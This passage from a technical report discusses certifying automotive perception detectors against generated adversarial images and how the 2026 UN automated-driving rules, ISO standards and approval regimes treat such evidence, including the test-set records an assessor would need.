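where $G$ is the generator, $P$ is the network under test and distances are in metres. The tool proved 218 cells correct (55 per cent), found a counterexample in 56 (14 per cent) and could not decide 126 (32 per cent). It took 208 hours, although the images were black and white and only 16 pixels square, and the network under test had a single hidden layer of 64 units. Unlike a random sample, a proved cell leaves no room for an unlucky gap between the tested points.

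Later methods handle larger networks by restricting which variations they check. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) consider only the straight line between two latent codes, for example from a face turned left to the same face turned right. The line remains a chain of straight segments after passing through many common kinds of network layer, so their method can track it closely, replacing only groups of short segments with boxes that enclose them. The method worked on a generator with 74,128 neurons and an attribute detector with 24,676, using faces 64 pixels square.

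The method can also bound the share of the line on which the detector keeps its answer. When Mirman and colleagues added a moustache to one face, they proved that the answer about beards stayed correct for between 83.522 and 83.528 per cent of the line. These bounds treat every point on the line as equally likely, so turning them into a rate for real roads would again require knowing how often each point occurs there.

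*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes AuditAI, a framework in which an auditor writes unit tests such as "accuracy stays above 95 per cent while the face is within a given angle of the camera". The model and the generator share an encoder that turns an image into a latent code. The bounds on the model's answer are calculated directly from this code, and they stay tighter because the calculation skips generating pixels. The paper reports that, on ImageNet, its models tolerate 25 per cent larger changes than models with pixel-based guarantees, at the same verified accuracy of 88 per cent.

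An approval authority can't use this shortcut to audit a finished detector from outside, because the manufacturer has to train its model together with the generator. The proof also covers only the steps after the encoder has produced its code. If the encoder gives the woman behind the van the code of an empty pavement, the vehicle can still miss her even if every later step works as proved.

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) and *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) come closer to road conditions by using generators that add weather to an existing image. The second paper's method, GCert, retrains the generator so that moving along one direction in its latent space changes one property smoothly and leaves the others alone, so the proof again has to cover only a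 line. For networks of three to six layers that read handwritten digits, GCert could give an exact result for each image in under four seconds. For a network that predicts steering angles from images of 256 by 128 pixels, it used looser bounds, so a failed proof may mean either that the network changes its answer or that the bounds were too wide.

| Work | Model under test | What varies | Result |
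|---|---|---|---|
| Serrano and colleagues | Distance to a lane marker, 16 by 16 pixels | Distance and angle | 55% of cells proved |
| Mirman and colleagues | Face attributes, 64 by 64 pixels | Line between two codes | Share bounded to within 0.2 points on average |
| Wu and colleagues | Object classifier, 32 by 32 pixels | Fog | 84, 64 and 11 of 100 images proved as the permitted change grew |
| Yuan and colleagues | Steering angle, 256 by 128 pixels | Fog | 96.2%, 75.2% and 61.7% of images proved in light, medium and heavy fog |

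A street image of 1024 by 2048 pixels has 64 times as many pixels as the largest images in the table. Wu and colleagues say the classifiers they can verify are smaller than popular ones such as ResNet. None of these experiments involves a detector that draws boxes. Yuan and colleagues expect the extension to object detection to be straightforward but did not test it. Their steering proofs also establish only that the network gives the same answer in fog as in the original image, so a network that steers wrongly in both would pass.

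A counterexample, like any other failure on a generated image, has to be checked to see whether the detector or the generator is at fault. Serrano and colleagues suggest that software can use their counterexamples without anyone looking at the pictures, because each one comes with a distance and an angle. But those numbers are only the intended label, and the generator may have drawn the marker somewhere else. Wu and colleagues have a better policy for approval. They acknowledge that the fault may lie in the generator, and they want people to examine both the counterexamples and the changes the generator has learned.

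Even a successful proof covers only what the generator can produce. Yuan and colleagues state that their method can't certify changes absent from the generator's training data. If no training picture showed a pedestrian in a reflective cape, a proof about every dusk scene in the latent space doesn't cover such a pedestrian, and the authority can't tell this from the result.

The proof may not cover even a familiar scene, since a photograph almost never matches a generated image pixel for pixel. To cover real photographs, the manufacturer would need to show that each one lies within some distance $\beta$ of an image the generator can draw, and then prove that the detector is right for every picture within $\beta$ of every generated one. The first step is a statistical claim about roads, so somebody would have to test it on a random sample of real photographs, and the result would again hold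 only for the conditions in that sample. The second step requires a much larger calculation than any in the table.

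## What approval rules and standards ask for as evidence

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted one set of technical rules for automated driving systems in two legal forms. Under these rules, a manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The rules are not based mainly on a fixed pass-or-fail test for detectors, so generated adversarial images would mainly serve as evidence in that argument.

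### The UN rules and when they apply

The two forms are UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, they cover Levels 3 to 5 of automation. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but may ask a person to take over, while a Level 5 car would need no human driver anywhere.

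The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that members of the 1958 agreement can sell one another's autonomous vehicles without further checks. It adds that the 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition.

Mutual recognition makes the first approval especially important. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft Regulation's paragraph on the powers of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. The United Kingdom replied that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page that tracks the negotiations. If the granting authority accepts a weak set of generated images, other countries may never examine them.

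Regulation No. 185 is legally a draft until it enters into force, which should happen at the end of January 2027. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave members six months to object, and the Regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. Stopping it would take objections from 13 of the 62 members, but more than half the members took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, which was too early for this Regulation.

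GlobalAutoRegs records that the forum established the global technical regulation on 24 June 2026. The regulation binds manufacturers in a country only once that country writes it into its own law, and Bennett Jones confirms that Canada still has to do so.

Regulators have also drafted guidance on applying the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a May 2026 draft that prints the regulatory text beside explanations and examples. The draft covers the credibility of simulation and the tests an authority can use to confirm a manufacturer's results. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the working party on automated vehicles sent a revised version to the forum in September for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. The Regulation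 could therefore be in force for a month or more before the forum adopts the guidance.

### What the manufacturer has to show

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft rules emphasise this argument, the safety case, over any single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

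A manufacturer might claim in its safety case that the vehicle avoids pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles at dusk. That claim depends on narrower claims that the detector finds such a pedestrian early enough, the tracker keeps tracking the pedestrian's position, and the planner brakes in time. Recorded traffic can support a claim about how often the detector misses people. An image generator can be used to search for kinds of scene that the manufacturer overlooked. If the search finds a miss and a staged scene confirms it, the manufacturer can repair the detector, show that another part of the vehicle compensates for the miss, or exclude the scene from the operational design domain where practical.

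The rules require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, which is its procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling risks from the first design to the last vehicle on the road. An auditor could examine who is allowed to reject a generated image, whether labellers see the detector's output before labelling, and how a confirmed failure reaches the engineers who can fix it. A simple check is to pick recorded failures at random and trace each from the image to the final decision. If the records are incomplete for 5 per cent of failures, a sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one incomplete record, and a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance.

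Manufacturers also have to combine virtual tests, track tests and trials on real roads. A generated image is a virtual test of one component. It can show that a detector may have trouble with a half-hidden pedestrian at dusk. Engineers still need a track test with a dummy to find out whether the vehicle stops, and road data to find out how often such scenes occur.

Under the general requirement, the system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, objected that the draft defines neither the human baseline nor a way to show that a system matches it. The objection is fair for perception. A manufacturer that wants to use a pass mark based on human performance for its detector would have to propose one and persuade the authority to accept it.

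The rules also affect which objects belong in a test set. Under the sorting procedure described earlier, a missed deer falls outside the detector's task if the detector has no animal classes. In May 2026, Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting experts noted that the text already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed a decision. Even without the new definition, a manufacturer would find it hard to dismiss a missed deer just because the detector has no class for it.

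Tests with a fixed procedure will continue for simpler systems. At a meeting in Tokyo in November 2026, a UN group on automatic emergency braking agreed that night tests with pedestrians were a priority, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group discussed light levels, scenarios and dummy design. It plans for the new requirements to take effect in September 2028. Generated images could help such a group decide which clothing, light levels and parked vehicles to test, but passing would still depend on a real vehicle braking for a dummy.

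### Letting the authority run the search

An authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on how an assessor should choose the scenarios for these tests. The version that GlobalAutoRegs summarises lets the assessor start from the claims in the manufacturer's safety case, and test virtually if the test stays within the tool's scope and capability.

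This would suit a new search for failures. If the safety case includes a universal claim, like the earlier one about pedestrians within 22 metres, the assessor could use a generator to look for a counterexample and then recreate it on a test track.

The assessor would need access to the detector, though, and the choice of search method would depend largely on how much the manufacturer grants. Guided diffusion requires the detector's gradients. Changing one feature at a time requires only the detector's output, but may take far more attempts. An authority that receives only a finished vehicle could show images to the vehicle's camera on a screen, but the screen's brightness and pixel grid would introduce new artefacts.

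### An image generator as a virtual test tool

The summaries of the UN rules by UN News and GlobalAutoRegs refer to virtual testing without specifically mentioning images from generative models. But a generator that supplies evidence for a safety case serves the same purpose as other virtual test tools, so it is reasonable to hold it to the same criteria.

Those criteria already appear in regulations and guidance. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the type-approval of fully automated vehicles. Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has an appendix on assessing the credibility of virtual test tools, and a UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, has an annex on the same subject.

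rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* lists what the draft global regulation demands. A manufacturer must document a tool's scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. rFpro works in simulation and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the list is specific enough to apply to a generator.

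The manufacturer should define the generator's scope by the conditions it has checked, because a generator will produce some picture for almost any prompt, including conditions that were rare or absent in its training data. A conventional simulator, by contrast, can't draw hail until somebody programs it. The scope might be, for example, edited photographs from a particular camera, showing city streets between noon and dusk, with pedestrians 10 to 40 metres away and partly hidden by parked vehicles. A safety case that relied on an image of a pedestrian in hail would then go outside the scope, even if the image looked excellent.

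Engineers can validate a braking simulator by comparing its stopping distances with those on a track. To validate an image generator, they need to check whether the detector detects and misses the same pedestrians in generated images as in real ones. The result applies only to that generator and detector together, because one detector may react to traces of generation that another ignores. If the manufacturer retrains the detector, it has to repeat at least part of the validation, even though the generator hasn't changed. Bennett Jones notes that the UN rules do not allow systems to rely on models that keep learning as they drive, so the detector should at least stay the same between updates.

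The manufacturer should report, with confidence intervals, how many apparent failures came from wrong labels, ambiguous content and artefacts, and how many recurred in real scenes. A single realism score would not be enough. In the invented example of the sorting procedure, 36 of 100 recorded failures were genuine detector errors. If 60 per cent of those recur in staged photographs, as in the other invented example, about 22 of the original 100 failures are detector errors that also occur in a real scene.

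The manufacturer also has to explain the other 78. Sorting accounts for 64, and the remaining 14 or so are misses that didn't recur on the track. An explanation such as "the generator's traces caused seven" must be supported by the neutral copies that show it. If nobody knows why a miss didn't recur, the manufacturer should leave it as an open discrepancy rather than count it as a generator fault.

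Most editing methods assume that an image's label is still correct after the edit. The manufacturer should state where this assumption is known to fail, for example with distant pedestrians, crowds or people whose legs are hidden. It should also say which features the search could not change, such as the colour of the van.

Some companies offer their image models only over the internet and may replace a model without keeping the old one available. An authority that enters the same prompt a year later could get a different image. Even with the same model, the image depends on the random seed, the number of denoising steps and sometimes the hardware. A manufacturer therefore has to store the images as well as the settings. If the authority may want to repeat a search, the manufacturer should use a model whose parameters it can archive.

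### Conditions that trigger a failure

At the June 2026 session, trade associations for carmakers and their suppliers said the UN rules rest on a safety case approach and established international standards. For a detector, the obvious starting point is ISO 21448, the standard for SOTIF, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough.

In the standard, a triggering condition is whatever in the scene sets off such a weakness. For the woman, it might be the dusk, the hidden legs, the colour of the van or some combination. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them, and the aim is to leave as few hazardous ones as possible, known or unknown. Generated adversarial images are well suited to finding hazardous scenarios that the engineers don't yet know about.

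Suppose the detector misses the woman only when it is dusk and the van is blue. An engineer who starts from a daytime scene with a white van and changes one feature at a time will find no misses. Starting from the failing image, the engineer will find that either change makes the failure disappear. To see that the combination matters, the engineer has to test all four pairings of lighting and van color. Ten features with two values each would give 1,024 versions of every scene, so the search has to concentrate on combinations that have already caused failures.

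Finding such conditions doesn't show how many remain unknown. To support a claim about how many remain, a manufacturer needs representative driving data, for the statistical reasons given earlier.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles. It connects the safety requirements for a trained model with the data used to build and test it, and with the argument that the model is safe enough. In an invented example, a manufacturer requires a stop-sign detector to detect a sign in 95 per cent of frames taken within 80 metres of it, stay below a limit on false detections, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

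Each requirement needs different test data. The detection rate needs pictures of signs at known distances, the limit on false detections needs many pictures without a stop sign, and the position requirement needs signs with measured locations. Verification then compares the detector's results with each required figure. This comparison can support the safety argument only if the manufacturer shows that the data suit the claim, for instance that they include enough worn signs, rain and low sun.

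How a detection rate is calculated can matter as much as the rate required. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, so a camera that records ten frames a second takes about 58 pictures of the sign. Five per cent of these is about three frames, which a tracker can easily cover if the detector misses them. But if the tester pools the frames from 20 approaches, a detector also reaches 95 per cent by finding the sign in every frame of 19 approaches and in no frame of the twentieth. The vehicle might then drive past that sign without stopping. A safer requirement would also limit how many frames the detector can miss in any one approach.

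Generated images that people have checked could support this argument, but differently for each requirement:

| Requirement | What generated images can add | What they can't replace |
|---|---|---|
| Detection in 95% of frames | Conditions that cause misses, such as a branch across the sign | A representative sample of approaches to real signs |
| Limit on false detections | Lookalikes, such as a red advertisement | A count of false detections over ordinary driving |
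| Position, 1.2 metres | A check that new surroundings don't disturb the estimate | Measured positions of real signs |

Position is the hardest of the three to test this way. With a camera focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide at a distance of 80 metres is 18.75 pixels wide in the picture. Moving the sign 1.2 metres sideways shifts it by 30 pixels, which a labeller would easily notice, but moving it 1.2 metres further away narrows it by only about a quarter of a pixel.

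If a generator redraws the sign one pixel too narrow, the sign will look about 4.5 metres further away than the distance recorded in the file. No labeller would notice this, and a system that estimates distance from the sign's size would appear to fail the requirement even though its estimate matches the image. For this requirement, the tester should start only from real photographs with measured distances and let the generator change only the surroundings.

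### Approval and self-certification

A manufacturer that seeks approval under Regulation No. 185 has to persuade an authority before it sells the vehicle. In the United States, the manufacturer itself certifies that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no authority approves the vehicle type in advance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles on the market, investigate defects and order recalls.

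The US vote for the global technical regulation did not change this system. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin a process for adopting all or part of a new regulation, and must explain in writing if it can't. In the same notice, the agency asked whether the draft's test procedures were feasible and whether any part conflicted with existing US standards.

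Under self-certification, generated images have a formal role only if a federal standard gives them one. A manufacturer can still use them internally, and it has good reason to keep the records. If its vehicles later hit pedestrians at dusk, investigators may want to know whether its engineers had seen similar failures and what they did about them. NHTSA could use generated images to decide which scenes to recreate with a vehicle it has bought, then base any finding on the real test.

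China has written a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national rules followed the draft global regulation but added more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that sells in several markets may therefore have to present the same images in different ways, which it can do only if it has kept the underlying records.

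### The record that a test set needs

An assessor should be able to trace any image from its creation to its effect on the safety case. The table lists the minimum record needed to do this.

| Part of the record | What to keep | What an assessor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Archived parameters, settings, random seeds | Whether the same settings produce the same images |
| Constraints | Masks, layouts, permitted changes, latent limits | Whether the search could reach the features that matter |
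| Search | Number of attempts, starting scenes, stopping rule | Whether 500 failures are 500 faults or one |
| Detector | Version, thresholds, full output for every image | Whether the tested detector is the one on the road |
| Rejected images | Every image, who rejected it, when and why | Whether rejection favoured the detector |
| Labellers | Questions, instructions, each person's answers | How much people agreed about each failure |
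| Real scenes | Photographs, conditions, failures that did not recur | How far the generated results apply to roads |

Rejected images are the easiest part of the evidence to leave out and among the most informative. Suppose a manufacturer generates 1,000 dusk scenes without regard to the detector's outputs, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 40. Reviewers who know the results reject 30 of those 40 images as unclear, along with 30 of the 960 in which the detector found the pedestrian. The manufacturer then reports 10 misses in 940 images, or 1.1 per cent, instead of 4 per cent for the full set.

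A higher rejection rate among the failures doesn't prove that the reviewers were biased, because faulty images are more common there. If the rejected images have been kept, the authority can send all 60 to new labellers who don't know the detector's results. If the new labellers accept 20 of the 30 rejected failures and 25 of the other 30, the miss rate becomes 30 in 985, or 3.0 per cent. If the manufacturer has deleted the rejected images, nobody can tell which of these miss rates is closer to the truth.

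The images and the labellers' answers are easy to store. An uncompressed colour image of 1024 by 2048 pixels takes up about 6.3 megabytes, so 10,000 of them fit on a small portable drive, and the answers take up almost no space. The manufacturer can replace the labellers' names with code numbers, because an assessor needs only to see whether the same three people judged every image.

The manufacturer should also keep the record open after approval, because the UN rules require vehicles to store safety-relevant data and manufacturers to monitor performance in service. If a vehicle on the road misses a pedestrian behind a van, engineers can look for the same kind of scene in the test set. If the generator never produced one, its scope has a gap. If it did, but reviewers rejected the image as unclear or the failure didn't recur on the track, the manufacturer should re-examine every other image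 it set aside for the same reason.
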